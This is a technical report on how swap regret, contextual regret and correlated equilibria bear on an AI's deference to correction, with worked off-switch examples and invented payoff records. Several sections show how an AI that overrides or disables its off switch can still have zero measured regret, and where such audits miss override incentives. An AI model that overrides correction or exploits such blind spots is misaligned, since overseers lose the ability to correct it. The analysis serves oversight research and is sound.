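# What low swap regret and calibrated play guarantee about an AI's deference to correction

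## Correction as a repeated game, and the claim to be judged

This section sets out the claim that an AI with low swap regret, which people correct repeatedly, will not consistently profit by overriding correction. Regret measures how much higher a decision maker's total payoff would have been over many rounds under some simple alternative policy. For swap regret, that policy replaces every occurrence of each action with the best single substitute for that action.

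The claim is attractive because a bound on regret holds without assuming that learning settles at an equilibrium, a state in which neither side could gain by changing its own behaviour. A reader with a list of the rounds and the AI's payoffs can check the claim by arithmetic and see which stronger claims the same regret figure doesn't support.

In this report, a correction is an overseer's attempt to stop, change or replace what the AI is about to do. The AI defers when it lets a correction take effect or waits for one. It overrides when it acts against a correction or without giving the overseer a chance to make one. The record lists the actions of both sides and the payoffs in each round.

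"Profit by overriding" can mean that the AI overrides and gains by it, or that it defers in some class of rounds and would have gained by overriding in those rounds. Low swap regret rules out large missed gains of the second kind, but it still allows overriding. An AI that overrides whenever it gains by doing so has nothing left to gain from swapping one action for another, so its swap regret can be zero.

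### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) modelled correction as a short game between a human and a robot. They were worried about robots with a fixed objective. A robot that must fetch coffee can't do so after someone switches it off, so it has a reason to disable the switch even if it has no instinct for self-preservation.

In the game the human can press an off switch and the robot can disable it. The robot has some action in prospect and moves first. It has three choices:

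- act at once and bypass the human, for instance by disabling the switch;
- announce the action and wait, after which the human either allows it or switches the robot off;
- switch itself off.

Let U be what the action is worth to the human. Acting at once yields U, and switching off yields 0. Waiting yields U if the human allows the action and 0 if she presses the switch. The robot aims to maximise the human's utility but has only a probability distribution over U.

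Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. A rational human allows the action when U is +10 and presses the switch when U is −10, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot gains 4 by waiting, even though its own best guess favours the action, because the human's decision provides information about the sign of U without lowering the robot's payoff. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the other two moves and is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

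If the human can make mistakes and judges correctly with probability q, whichever value U has, waiting is worth 10q − 4, which beats acting at once only when q exceeds 0.6. A human who presses the switch at random, without regard to U, gives the robot no reason to wait. The paper's example is a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. What the car ought to do is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

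For a robot whose uncertainty about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting has an exact form:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, π′ is the slope of that function, and C is the event that the human reverses the robot's best guess. The positive part grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's decisions follow U. The negative part is what the robot would lose if reversals came at random, like lightning. (The authors' word for C is "correction", and they also apply it to a human who lets the robot run when its best guess was to switch itself off.)

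Deference in this model therefore depends on the robot being uncertain about what the human wants and on the human being fairly rational. A robot that is certain of U has reason to defer only if the human is perfectly rational. Designers cannot simply add more uncertainty, because a robot that is less confident than its evidence warrants produces less value.

Later papers kept the structure of the game but changed how the human is modelled. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) reduces the uncertainty to two yes-or-no questions: whether the human prefers the action to the off switch, and whether she will act rationally. It treats acting directly as circumventing her. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human's choices are noisy, and she first sends the robot a message consisting of a set of choices. If the robot defers, she then decides whether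 to switch it off.

### From one round to many

*The Off-Switch Game* models a single round and leaves the sequential case to future work. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies that case. At each step, the AI and the human choose simultaneously. The AI either plays (acts on its own) or asks, and the human either trusts or oversees. The human's judgement takes effect only when the AI asks and the human oversees. Overman and Bayati deliberately left out forced intervention to isolate what would lead an AI to ask.

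The paper's main guarantee applies to Markov potential games, in which a single shared function measures how much any player gains by changing its own policy. In these games, if the human gets no separate benefit from being asked more often, a switch from asking to playing that raises the AI's value cannot lower the human's.

They tried this on a grid with lava in the corridors, where the AI's original route ran straight through it. Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 training iterations, and both players' rates of intervention dropped from about half of all steps to 28.2%. The result is encouraging about coordination but less informative about conflict, because both players received the same reward and the "human" was a program that learned alongside the AI.

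A regret bound needs fewer assumptions. Suppose the game lasts T rounds. In round t, the AI chooses an action a_t from a short list, such as acting at once, waiting or switching off, and the overseer chooses b_t, such as allowing or stopping. The AI receives a payoff u(a_t, b_t) and the overseer receives v(a_t, b_t). The bound doesn't assume that u and v are related, or that the overseer is rational, consistent or well informed.

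In *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell give a procedure that one player can follow in such a setting using its own payoffs and the history of play, without knowing the other side's payoffs. They prove that the player's average regrets go to zero with probability one, however the others choose, provided that the players' choices within a round are independent of one another given the history.

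Claiming that play reaches a Nash equilibrium, in which each side independently chooses a best reply to the other, is stronger than claiming low regret. No known method finds such an equilibrium quickly in every two-player game, and Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, reviews the evidence that none exists. He describes the absence of regret as a relaxed notion of rationality that algorithms can easily reach. In his example, two players of a modified rock-paper-scissors cycle through the same six pairs of moves forever, yet over time neither has any swap regret. An overseer and an AI could also cycle, with strict supervision followed by lax supervision, and a regret bound would still apply.

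In the off-switch game, the human moves after the robot and has nothing to decide if the robot has already acted. In the repeated game, b_t must therefore stand for what the overseer would do if the AI waited. Regret cannot be computed from a record that omits this for the rounds where the AI acted at once. The classical model also assumes that an action affects only the payoff of its own round. If an AI disables its off switch in round 10 and leaves it disabled, it changes every later round as well, and a round-by-round comparison does not count those later effects.

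The list of actions also has to be finite. *On Local Regret* (Bowling and Zinkevich, 2012) gives a case with infinitely many actions in which high payoffs always lie just beyond the largest action tried so far, so average regret cannot approach zero. An AI that writes free text has too many possible outputs to list, so someone has to sort them into types such as "waited" and "acted at once". The regret figure will depend on the types they choose.

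### Whose payoff the regret measures

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the robot the human's utility as its own goal, so their game has one reward, while the repeated game has two. Overman and Bayati's definition allows the two rewards to differ, but their guarantee requires the potential structure to link them. Overman and Bayati also give a weaker version of the guarantee for players whose values never differ by more than δ. Then, if the AI gains more than 2δ by acting instead of asking, the human gains as well.

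Swap regret has no such link, because it is calculated from the AI's payoff alone. An invented record of 100 rounds illustrates the consequence. In 70 rounds the action is harmless and the overseer would allow it, and in the other 30 it is harmful and she would stop it. For each action that goes ahead, she gains 1 if it is harmless and loses 5 if it is harmful, while the AI gets 1 either way. The AI gets 0 if the action does not go ahead.

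| Conduct of the AI | AI's total payoff | Overseer's total payoff | Swap regret, AI paid per completed action | Swap regret, AI paid what the overseer gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always acts at once | 100 | −80 | 0 | 150 |
| Always waits | 70 | 70 | 30 | 0 |

If the AI receives a payoff for each action it completes, an AI that overrides the overseer in every round has zero swap regret, and the overseer loses 80 in total. An AI that defers in every round has a swap regret of 30, because acting at once would have brought it 30 more. If the conduct and the overseer stay the same but the AI's payoff is whatever the overseer gains, the AI that defers has the lower swap regret.

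A report of low swap regret therefore needs to state the payoff function used. When that function matches what the overseer wants, low swap regret is evidence against harmful overrides. If the function instead rewards each completed action, a training process that drove swap regret to zero would teach this AI to override the overseer.

### External regret and swap regret in symbols

Both kinds of regret come from one quantity. For actions i and j, let S(i to j) be the total gain from playing j in the rounds where the AI played i, with everything else left as it was:

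S(i to j) = the sum, over all rounds t in which a_t = i, of u(j, b_t) − u(i, b_t)

Bowling and Zinkevich call this the basic building block of regret. It is positive if j would have done better than i in those rounds, negative if worse, and S(i to i) is always 0. "Everything else" includes the overseer's behaviour, so if overriding in round 3 would have made her stricter from round 4 on, S does not include the resulting loss.

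External regret is how much more the AI would have earned by playing the best single action in every round:

External regret = the largest value, over all j, of the sum over i of S(i to j)

Swap regret is how much more it would have earned by replacing each of its actions, wherever it used it, with the best substitute:

Swap regret = the sum over i of the largest S(i to j) over all j

The formula for external regret takes the maximum once, over a single substitute for the whole record, while the formula for swap regret takes it separately for each action. In *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, Blum and Mansour give an example of the kind of complaint swap regret addresses, in which an investor is told that every time he bought IBM, he should have bought Microsoft instead.

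Here are invented totals for an AI with the three moves of the off-switch game. The overseer makes mistakes, and waiting carries a small penalty.

| What the AI played | Gain from acting at once instead | Gain from waiting instead | Gain from switching off instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0 | +20 | −10 |
| Wait | +15 | 0 | −40 |
| Switch off | −25 | −30 | 0 |
| Column total | −10 | −10 | −50 |

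External regret is the best column total, −10, so no single action played throughout would have matched the AI's payoff. Swap regret is the sum of each row's best entry, 20 + 15 + 0 = 35. An auditor who looked only at external regret would find nothing to object to, even though the AI acted at once in rounds where waiting would have yielded 20 more, and waited in rounds where acting at once would have yielded 15 more.

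The claim about correction depends on the entry S(wait to act at once), here 15, which is how much more the AI would have earned by overriding in every round where it deferred. Each row of the table contains a zero, so no row's largest entry can be negative, and swap regret is at least as large as any single entry. Therefore, if an AI's swap regret is at most R, overriding in all the rounds where it waited would have earned it at most R more. The 20 in the top row comes from overrides that lost the AI money. A profitable override adds nothing to swap regret, however much it harmed the overseer.

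Swap regret is never negative, and proofs in *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games* (2024) rely on this. External regret can be negative, as the table shows, though some authors count negative values as zero. Swap regret is never smaller than external regret, because the replacement plans it considers include those that use the same substitute for every action. With N actions, there are N single substitutes and N to the power N replacement plans, so three actions give 3 substitutes and 27 plans.

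Authors use these names differently. Hartline writes "best-in-hindsight regret" for external regret and treats "internal regret" as another name for swap regret. Most others use "internal regret" for the gain from replacing a single action with one other, which would be 20 in the table. Blum and Mansour, in *From External to Internal Regret*, introduced swap regret as a somewhat stronger notion that allows several replacements at once and can be up to N times as large as internal regret. An appendix to *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (2023) shows that when there are many actions, an algorithm that plays uniformly at random already has low internal regret on average, since no single action accounts for more than a small share of the rounds. Low internal regret may therefore be very weak evidence about an AI with a long list of actions.

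Game theorists care about swap regret mainly because play approaches a correlated equilibrium when every player keeps it low. An AI can achieve low swap regret by forecasting the overseer accurately and choosing its best reply to the forecast. Regret guarantees are possible because they compare the AI only with simple alternative policies. No algorithm can guarantee doing well compared with the best possible choice in every round. The Blum and Mansour chapter proves this for losses between 0 and 1. In each round, an adversary can assign a loss of 0 to the action the AI is least likely to choose and a loss of 1 to every other action. Over T rounds with N actions, this forces an expected shortfall of at least T(1 − 1/N), which is two thirds of a point per round when there are three actions.

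Total regret tends to grow with the length of the record, so comparisons use the average per round, which is the total divided by T. If the table covered 500 rounds, average swap regret would be 35/500 = 0.07. A "no regret" theorem usually guarantees sublinear regret, meaning that the total grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average goes to zero even though the total may keep rising. Suppose the total equals ten times the square root of T. After 100 rounds it is 100 points, or 1 per round. After 10,000 rounds it has risen to 1,000, but the average has fallen to 0.1. Whether 0.1 is low depends on how many points an override could earn. It is small if a single override could earn 10 points, but large if the most an override could earn is 0.2.

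## Computing the AI's regret from a record, by action and by situation

The formula for swap regret groups the rounds in the record by the action the AI took and treats each group separately. Roth (2025) observes in the lecture slides *Minimizing Swap Regret* that an algorithm therefore has no swap regret if it has no external regret within each group.

### A record of 300 rounds

Suppose an AI can comply (let a correction take effect), ask (wait for the overseer to decide), or override. Complying and asking both count as deferring. In this invented record, the AI used each action in 100 rounds, and the table gives average payoffs per round.

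| What the AI did | Rounds | Payoff from complying | Payoff from asking | Payoff from overriding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 100 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Ask | 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Override | 100 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The AI received the payoffs where row and column match. The others are payoffs it would have received if it had played a different action. An auditor normally has to estimate those, but the example takes them as known.

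The AI earned 50 + 100 + 60 = 210 in total. Complying in every round would have earned 50 + 0 + 20 = 70, asking in every round 0 + 100 + 10 = 110, and overriding in every round 80 + 0 + 60 = 140. The best of these, overriding, would have earned 70 less than the AI did, so the AI's external regret is −70.

We compute swap regret one row at a time. In the rounds where the AI complied, overriding would have earned 80 instead of 50, a gain of 30. In the rounds where it asked, either alternative would have lost 100. In the rounds where it overrode, complying would have lost 40 and asking 50. Swap regret is therefore 30 + 0 + 0 = 30, or 0.1 per round.

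External regret misses the 30 because always overriding would also change the rounds where the AI asked, and would lose 100 there. Hartline explains that it is still fair to count the 30 against the AI, because a learner that uses different actions in different rounds reveals that it had some information distinguishing those rounds. Low swap regret requires the learner to have made full use of that information. *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2023) finds external regret inadequate in many applications for a similar reason, which is that a player's own action can carry information about what the other players are doing.

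The gap between the two measures can be much wider than in this record. *Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Farina and Zhang, 2026) describes a learner with three actions that take turns giving a reward of 1 while the other two give nothing. The learner plays action 3 whenever action 3 is rewarded, but it plays 1 when 2 is rewarded and 2 when 1 is rewarded. Over 300 rounds it earns 100, the same as any fixed action would have earned, so its external regret is zero. Exchanging actions 1 and 2 would have earned 300, so its swap regret is 200. If action 1 were complying and action 2 overriding, this AI would comply only when overriding was rewarded and override only when complying was rewarded, and its external regret would still be zero. An exercise in Blum and Mansour's chapter is to show that the ratio between the two regrets has no upper limit, even with three actions.

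### Two ways to remove the regret

The AI in the 300-round record can eliminate its 30 points of swap regret by overriding in the 100 rounds where it used to comply. It then earns 240 points. Its override group now contains 200 rounds, so we have to redo the comparison. Overriding earned 80 + 60 = 140 points in those rounds, while complying would have earned 70 and asking 10. No replacement would earn more, so swap regret is zero. The AI now overrides in twice as many rounds as before.

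The regret fell from 30 to zero because the AI now takes the profitable overrides that it used to pass up. The fall is therefore a sign of less deference, not more.

The regret also disappears if the payoffs change so that overriding no longer benefits the AI in those rounds. Suppose the overseer charges the AI a fixed amount for every override, because she cannot tell the sorts of round apart. The table shows how the result depends on the charge and the AI's conduct.

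| Charge per override | Conduct of the AI | Rounds with an override | Swap regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | As in the record | 100 | 30 |
| 0 | Overrides where it used to comply | 200 | 0 |
| 0.33 | As in the record | 100 | 0 |
| 0.33 | Overrides where it used to comply | 200 | 0 |
| 0.5 | As in the record | 100 | 10 |
| 0.5 | Complies where it used to override | 0 | 0 |

A charge of at least 0.3 makes complying at least as good as overriding in the first 100 rounds, since it lowers the payoff from overriding from 0.8 to 0.5 or less. Above 0.4, the overrides that the AI did carry out also create regret. At a charge of 0.5, they earn 0.1 each where complying would have earned 0.2, and the AI can remove that regret only by stopping those overrides. Pressure to reduce swap regret therefore favours the overseer once the charge is high enough that complying earns more than overriding.

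The charge has to be part of the payoff that shapes the AI's behaviour. If the auditor includes it only when calculating regret, the reported regret falls but the AI's incentive to override doesn't change.

At a charge of 0.33, two quite different patterns of conduct both have zero swap regret. In one, the AI overrides in 200 rounds, although in 100 of those it would earn slightly more by complying (0.5 against 0.47). Its swap regret is still zero because a substitute for overriding must apply in every round where the AI overrode. In the other 100 rounds, overriding earns 0.27 and complying earns 0.2, so replacing every override would gain 3 points and lose 7.

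### When the AI can only defer or override

Many discussions of correction reduce the choice to two actions, defer and override. With only two actions, swap regret adds almost nothing to external regret, and the proof is short. In the previous section's notation, let x = S(defer to override), the gain from overriding in the rounds where the AI deferred, and let y = S(override to defer), the gain from deferring in the rounds where it overrode.

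A policy of always overriding changes only the rounds where the AI deferred, so it gains x. A policy of always deferring changes only the rounds where the AI overrode, so it gains y. Therefore:

External regret = max(x, y)

Swap regret = max(x, 0) + max(y, 0)

Neither term in the second line can exceed max(x, y, 0), which is external regret with negative values counted as zero. It follows that

Swap regret ≤ 2 × max(external regret, 0)

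Swap regret reaches its maximum of twice external regret when the AI loses as much by wrongly deferring as by wrongly overriding. Suppose it defers in 100 rounds where overriding would have earned 0.2 more per round, and overrides in 100 rounds where deferring would have earned 0.2 more per round. Always deferring would have gained 20, and so would always overriding, so external regret is 20. Swap regret adds the two gains and is 40.

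The argument fails with three actions because switching to a fixed policy then changes two groups of rounds at once, and a loss in one can offset a gain in the other, whereas with two actions it changes only one group. For a system that can only defer or override, low swap regret therefore means little more than that neither always deferring nor always overriding would have given it a much higher payoff.

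The result also depends on how the auditor lists the actions. If the auditor counts complying and asking as one action, "defer", the 300-round record has two groups. In the 200 rounds where the AI deferred, it earned 150, and overriding would have earned 80. In the 100 rounds where it overrode, it earned 60, and neither form of deferring would have earned more than 20. Swap regret is now zero, although the AI did nothing differently. The 30 points it could have gained by overriding are no longer counted, because they are now part of a larger group in which overriding would have earned less overall.

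### Regret within a situation

Grouping rounds by action can mix rounds that have little in common. Suppose the overseer watches closely by day and seldom looks at night. The AI defers in 100 rounds by day, when overriding would have lost it 0.6 each time, and in 100 rounds at night, when overriding would have gained it 0.4 each time. Overriding instead of deferring in all 200 rounds would have changed the AI's total payoff by 40 − 60 = −20. No swap is profitable, so swap regret is zero.

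Contextual swap regret lets the substitute depend on the situation as well as on the action. Write S_s(i to j) for the gain from playing j instead of i, counting only rounds in situation s. Then:

Contextual swap regret = the sum, over all situations s and actions i, of the largest S_s(i to j) over all j

Replacing deferring with overriding at night gains 40, the most any substitute gains there, and no substitute for deferring by day gains anything. Contextual swap regret is 40, or 0.2 per round. It is never smaller than ordinary swap regret, because the same substitute can be used in every situation, and the two are equal when there is only one situation.

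The same split applies to the AI that overrode in 200 rounds at a charge of 0.33. If an auditor can tell the two kinds of round apart, the AI's contextual swap regret is 3 instead of zero, and those 3 points come from overrides that lost it money.

An overseer may want to know an AI's contextual swap regret without wanting to reduce it. In the day-and-night record, she can use it to see that the AI would get a higher payoff by overriding at night, which she couldn't see from ordinary swap regret. But if a developer trained the AI to reduce its contextual swap regret and left the payoffs unchanged, the AI would learn to override at night. Its contextual swap regret would fall from 40 to zero, and the number of overrides would rise from none to 100. Closer supervision at night would also bring the regret to zero, but the AI would still defer throughout.

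The two-action result holds within each situation. If an AI can only defer or override, its contextual swap regret is at most twice the sum of its positive external regrets, computed separately for each situation. An auditor of such an AI therefore gains little by computing swap regret instead of external regret, but may gain a lot by computing either one separately for each situation.

### Which situations an auditor can use

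Contextual swap regret is a special case of a more general definition in Blum and Mansour's *From External to Internal Regret*, which uses a list of time-selection functions and a list of modification rules. A time-selection function gives each round a weight between 0 and 1 for how much it counts. A modification rule takes the history and the chosen action and returns an action to play instead. Regret is the largest improvement available from any of the listed rules under any of the listed weightings.

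External regret and swap regret both give every round full weight and differ only in which rules they allow. A rule can depend on the history, so if the history includes the time, "override instead of deferring at night, and change nothing by day" is a single rule. Contextual swap regret is the regret against the best rule of this kind.

With three actions and ten situations, there are 3 to the power 30 such rules, about 200 trillion. The calculation is still short, because an auditor can treat each pair of a situation and an action separately. This takes 10 × 3 × 3 = 90 sums, of which 30 compare an action with itself and are zero.

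Fractional weights are useful when nobody can label the situation with certainty. Suppose the auditor has lost the timestamps and uses a classifier that gives every night round a weight of 0.9 and every day round a weight of 0.1. The weighted gain from overriding is then 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 60 = 30. This is most of the 40 points that exact labels would give, whereas the unweighted total was a loss.

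Lehrer's *A Wide Range No-Regret Theorem* (2002) uses a similar construction, in which an "activeness function" marks the rounds that count. His example is a decision maker who wants a good record on especially important days, such as weekends. The situations may overlap, so a round can belong both to "night" and to "just after a correction". He also considers the rounds that follow a particular action and a particular move by the other side. An overseer could use these to check whether overriding works better when she has just let something through.

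Lehrer proves that for any countable list of such comparisons, some strategy has no long-run regret against any of them, whatever the other side does. The list can include every comparison that a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of internal states, can carry out. *Online Learning with Transductive Regret* gives an efficient algorithm for rules that act on sequences of actions instead of single actions. Such a rule could replace the second of two consecutive deferrals and leave the first unchanged.

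Lehrer's guarantee is about the limit, and it covers only situations that keep recurring. If a situation arises ten times and never again, the AI may do badly in all ten rounds without violating it. Blum and Mansour bound the regret after a finite number of rounds. With N actions, M time-selection functions and K modification rules, they show that an algorithm can keep the regret for every combination below a constant times

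√(T · N · log(MK))

The number of situations appears only inside the logarithm, so the bound grows slowly as situations are added. With three actions, seven rules change at most one action (six replacements, plus the rule that changes nothing). Going from one situation to 100 raises MK from 7 to 700, and the bound grows by a factor of about 1.8. This bound applies to each situation separately, so the contextual total, which sums regret across situations, can be larger.

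A situation, like Lehrer's activeness function, can depend on the history and on the action the AI is about to take, but not on what the other side does in the same round. The auditor therefore cannot use "rounds in which the overseer would have allowed the action" as a situation unless the AI could have known the overseer's decision beforehand. Otherwise, the auditor would be comparing the AI with someone who knew that decision before acting.

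Very fine categories cause a different problem, because chance alone produces regret in them. Suppose the AI deferred in 10,000 rounds, and a fair coin decided in each whether overriding would have gained or lost 1 point, so overriding was worth nothing on average. Treated as one situation, these rounds still have an expected swap regret of about 40 points, because the auditor counts the total gain from overriding if it is positive and counts zero if it is negative. Divided into 100 situations of 100 rounds, they have an expected regret of about 400 points. If every round is its own situation, the figure is about 5,000.

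Blum and Mansour found the same effect with actions in place of situations. In their example, the losses are fair coin flips, except that each action in turn has a tiny advantage for a stretch of rounds. The policy with the lowest expected loss switches to whichever action has the advantage. But it has more swap regret than a policy that never leaves its first action, because in every stretch some other action does better by luck. So an AI that varies its behaviour sensibly can have a higher measured swap regret than one that always does the same thing. To keep chance from dominating the result, an auditor should choose a modest number of situations before looking at the payoffs, and check how many rounds fall into each.

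### What a low average permits in rare categories

If the AI deferred in only a small fraction of the recorded rounds, its regret can be small when averaged over all rounds but large when averaged over the deferrals.

Let the record have T rounds and let e be average swap regret, so that total swap regret is eT. Let p be the share of rounds in which the AI deferred, counting deferring as a single action. As the previous section showed, overriding in all those rounds would have gained the AI at most the total, eT. There are pT of them. The average gain per deferred round is therefore at most

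eT / pT = e/p

If e is 0.01 and p is 0.02, the bound is 0.5. In a record of 10,000 rounds, total swap regret would be 100 and the AI would have deferred 200 times, so each deferral may have lowered its payoff by half a point on average. Half a point is half the full range when payoffs run from 0 to 1.

| Share of rounds in which the AI deferred | Largest average gain from overriding there, if average swap regret is 0.01 |
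|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.02 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 1 |

The bound in the last row is uninformative for payoffs between 0 and 1, since no override could gain more than 1. In the 300-round record, however, the bound is exact. Average swap regret was 0.1 and the AI complied in a third of the rounds, so the bound is 0.1 divided by 1/3, or 0.3. The true gain from overriding in those rounds was also 0.3 (0.8 − 0.5), because all of the regret came from them.

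Corrections are likely to be rare in any system that mostly works. If the overseer steps in once in fifty rounds and the AI complies each time, complying has a share of 0.02, and the AI could have a strong incentive to resist her in those rounds even if its average swap regret looks negligible. The share is also small if the AI overrides nearly every correction. In both cases, average swap regret gives the least assurance about the rounds that matter most to the overseer.

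When p is 0.02, average swap regret must be at most 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 to guarantee that overriding would have gained at most 0.05 per deferral. Dagan and colleagues estimate that the number of rounds the classical methods need grows with 1/e², so reducing average swap regret by a factor of ten takes about a hundred times as many rounds.

The bound on regret in a single situation has to be calculated from contextual swap regret. In the day-and-night record, ordinary swap regret was zero, so dividing it by the share of rounds at night gives a bound of zero, even though overriding at night would have gained 0.4 per night round. Average contextual swap regret was 0.2 and half of all rounds were at night, which gives a bound of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, matching the actual gain.

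An auditor with the full record can avoid the problem by dividing the gain from overriding by the number of rounds in which the AI deferred. Lehrer points out that having no regret on this average is stronger than having none on the average over all rounds, and his theorem guarantees the stronger property in the long run for any action the AI keeps using. For comparisons with a single fixed action in each situation, Blum and Mansour also give a finite bound that depends on the losses within that situation, not on the length of the whole record. In the worst case, the bound on total regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds in the situation, so four times as many rounds halve the bound on average regret. When the AI can only defer or override, the two-action result extends this bound to swap regret, up to a factor of two.

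Blum and Mansour's chapter applies the same arithmetic to actions that are always inferior. Suppose that complying earns the AI at least d more than overriding, whatever the overseer does. Each override then adds at least d to total swap regret, so an AI with average swap regret e can have overridden in at most a share e/d of the rounds. If e is 0.01 and d is 0.2, the AI overrode in at most 5% of rounds. Low swap regret limits how often the AI overrides here only because overriding always earns it less than complying.

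Low external regret gives no such limit. For example, a record might have 200 rounds. In the first 100, the payoffs are 1 for complying, 0 for asking and 0.9 for overriding. In the other 100, they are 0.1, 1 and 0. Complying beats overriding by 0.1 in every round. An AI that overrides in the first 100 rounds and asks in the rest gets a total payoff of 190, while the best fixed action, complying, would have given 110. Its external regret is −80, even though it overrode in half the rounds when complying was better. Its average swap regret is 0.05, and dividing that by the margin of 0.1 gives one half, the share of rounds in which it overrode.

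## What follows when both sides have low swap regret

So far we have computed only the AI's regret. The overseer also chooses actions and receives payoffs, so we can compute her swap regret in the same way. If both regrets are low, the record forms what game theorists call a correlated equilibrium, and their results about such equilibria apply to correction.

### From the record to an equilibrium

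For a record of T rounds, the distribution D assigns each pair of actions the share of rounds in which it occurred. If the AI deferred while the overseer corrected in 30 rounds out of 100, D assigns that pair 0.3.

Suppose a mediator draws a pair of actions from D, one for the AI and one for the overseer, and privately tells each side its own. D is a correlated equilibrium if neither side can gain by departing from its recommended action. It is an e-correlated equilibrium if neither side can gain more than e on average by following any rule that replaces recommended actions with others.

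The theorem is that if the AI and the overseer each have average swap regret of at most e, then D is an e-correlated equilibrium. To prove it, note that drawing a pair from D is the same as picking a round of the record at random. The AI's average gain from a replacement plan f is therefore

(1/T) × the sum, over all rounds t, of u(f(a_t), b_t) − u(a_t, b_t)

The largest value of this expression over all plans f is the AI's average swap regret, which is at most e. The same argument, with the overseer's payoff v and her actions b_t, gives the corresponding bound for her and completes the proof.

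The converse also holds, because the two conditions compare the same numbers. Hartline states the exact case, where e is zero: play has no swap regret if and only if the distribution of play is a correlated equilibrium.

If we know only that each side's average external regret is at most e, the proof covers only plans that replace every action with the same one. D is then an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, meaning neither side would gain much by committing in advance to a single action. In the 300-round record from the previous section, the AI's external regret was −70, so the record easily meets the AI's half of this weaker condition. It misses the AI's half of the condition for an exact correlated equilibrium by 0.1 per round, because the AI would have gained by overriding in the rounds where it complied.

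Hartline gives an example in which both players have zero external regret but positive swap regret. In his modified rock-paper-scissors, a tie is much worse than a loss. Suppose the players alternate between scissors against paper and paper against scissors. Each gets 0 on average. Always playing rock would also have given 0, always playing paper −3.5 and always playing scissors −2.5, so neither player has external regret. But whenever a player used paper, the other used scissors, so playing rock in those rounds would have won. When each player has only two actions, zero external regret implies zero swap regret, so an example like this needs at least three.

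### What it means to obey the recommendation

The equilibrium condition is often called obedience, but it means that the AI obeys an imaginary mediator, not the overseer. No mediator exists in the record, so the "recommendation" is just the action the AI took. An AI that overrides whenever the mediator recommends it is perfectly obedient in this sense.

In an exact equilibrium, obedience means that the AI would not have gained on average by overriding in the rounds where it deferred. In an e-correlated equilibrium, its average gain from overriding in those rounds can be as high as e divided by the share of rounds in which it deferred, which is the bound from the previous section.

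An auditor who reads that a system is "near" a correlated equilibrium should check the definition. *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* points out that some researchers count only departures from a single recommended action. That condition corresponds to low internal regret, which a system with many actions can achieve by acting at random.

### A correction game with many equilibria

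The theorem doesn't determine how often the AI defers. A game with two actions per player shows this: the AI defers or overrides, and the overseer lets it go or corrects it. The AI's payoff is listed first.

| | Overseer lets go | Overseer corrects |
|---|---|---|
| AI defers | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| AI overrides | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The AI does better by overriding when the overseer lets go (7 instead of 6) and by deferring when the overseer corrects (2 instead of 0). The overseer does better by correcting when the AI defers, but if the AI overrides a correction, both get 0. These are the payoffs of the game of Chicken.

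Let DL be the share of rounds in which the AI defers and the overseer lets go, DC the share in which it defers and she corrects, and OL and OC the same for overriding. Both sides have zero swap regret exactly when four conditions hold:

- DL ≤ 2 × DC, or the AI would gain by overriding where it deferred;
- 2 × OC ≤ OL, or the AI would gain by deferring where it overrode;
- DL ≤ 2 × OL, or the overseer would gain by correcting where she let go;
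- 2 × OC ≤ DC, or the overseer would gain by letting go where she corrected.

All four conditions hold if the AI always defers and the overseer always corrects, or if the AI always overrides and the overseer always lets go. They also hold for any mixture of these two records, because DL and OC are then both zero. The AI can therefore defer in any share of rounds, from 0 to 1, while neither side has any swap regret.

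| Record | Share of rounds in which the AI defers | AI's average payoff | Overseer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defer and correct | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Always override and let go | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| Half of each | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Half defer and let go, a quarter defer and correct, a quarter override and let go | 0.75 | 5.25 | 5.25 |

The overseer's payoff ranges from 2 to 7 across these records, and neither regret figure can be used to distinguish them. A record in which the AI always defers and the overseer always lets go would give both sides 6, but it is not an equilibrium. Each side would have a swap regret of 1 per round because it could have earned that much more by taking advantage of the other. The first and third conditions together allow this outcome in at most half of the rounds.

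The fourth condition affects the share of corrections that the AI accepts, a statistic an overseer might be tempted to rely on. In every correlated equilibrium with any corrections, the AI accepts at least two thirds of them. This bound comes from the overseer's regret rather than the AI's, because she would do better to stop correcting if the AI resisted more than a third of her corrections. In the record with half of each, the AI accepts every correction but still overrides in half of all rounds, because the overseer corrects only when the AI is going to defer.

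The share of deference need not settle over time either. Suppose the two sides play defer and correct for 10 rounds, override and let go for the next 100, defer and correct for the next 1,000, and so on, with each block ten times as long as the last. Neither side ever has any swap regret. The share of deference so far is 91% after 1,110 rounds and 9% after 11,110, and it keeps swinging between those values. This is consistent with theorems about learning with low swap regret, which show that play approaches the set of correlated equilibria, because this record is always in that set.

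### Making deference the only equilibrium

The most direct way to get the AI to defer is to change its payoffs. If each override lowers its payoff by 1.5, the AI gets 5.5 instead of 7 for overriding an overseer who lets go, and −1.5 for overriding one who corrects. Deferring is then better by at least 0.5 whatever the overseer does, so an AI with average swap regret of 0.01 can override in at most 0.01/0.5 = 2% of rounds.

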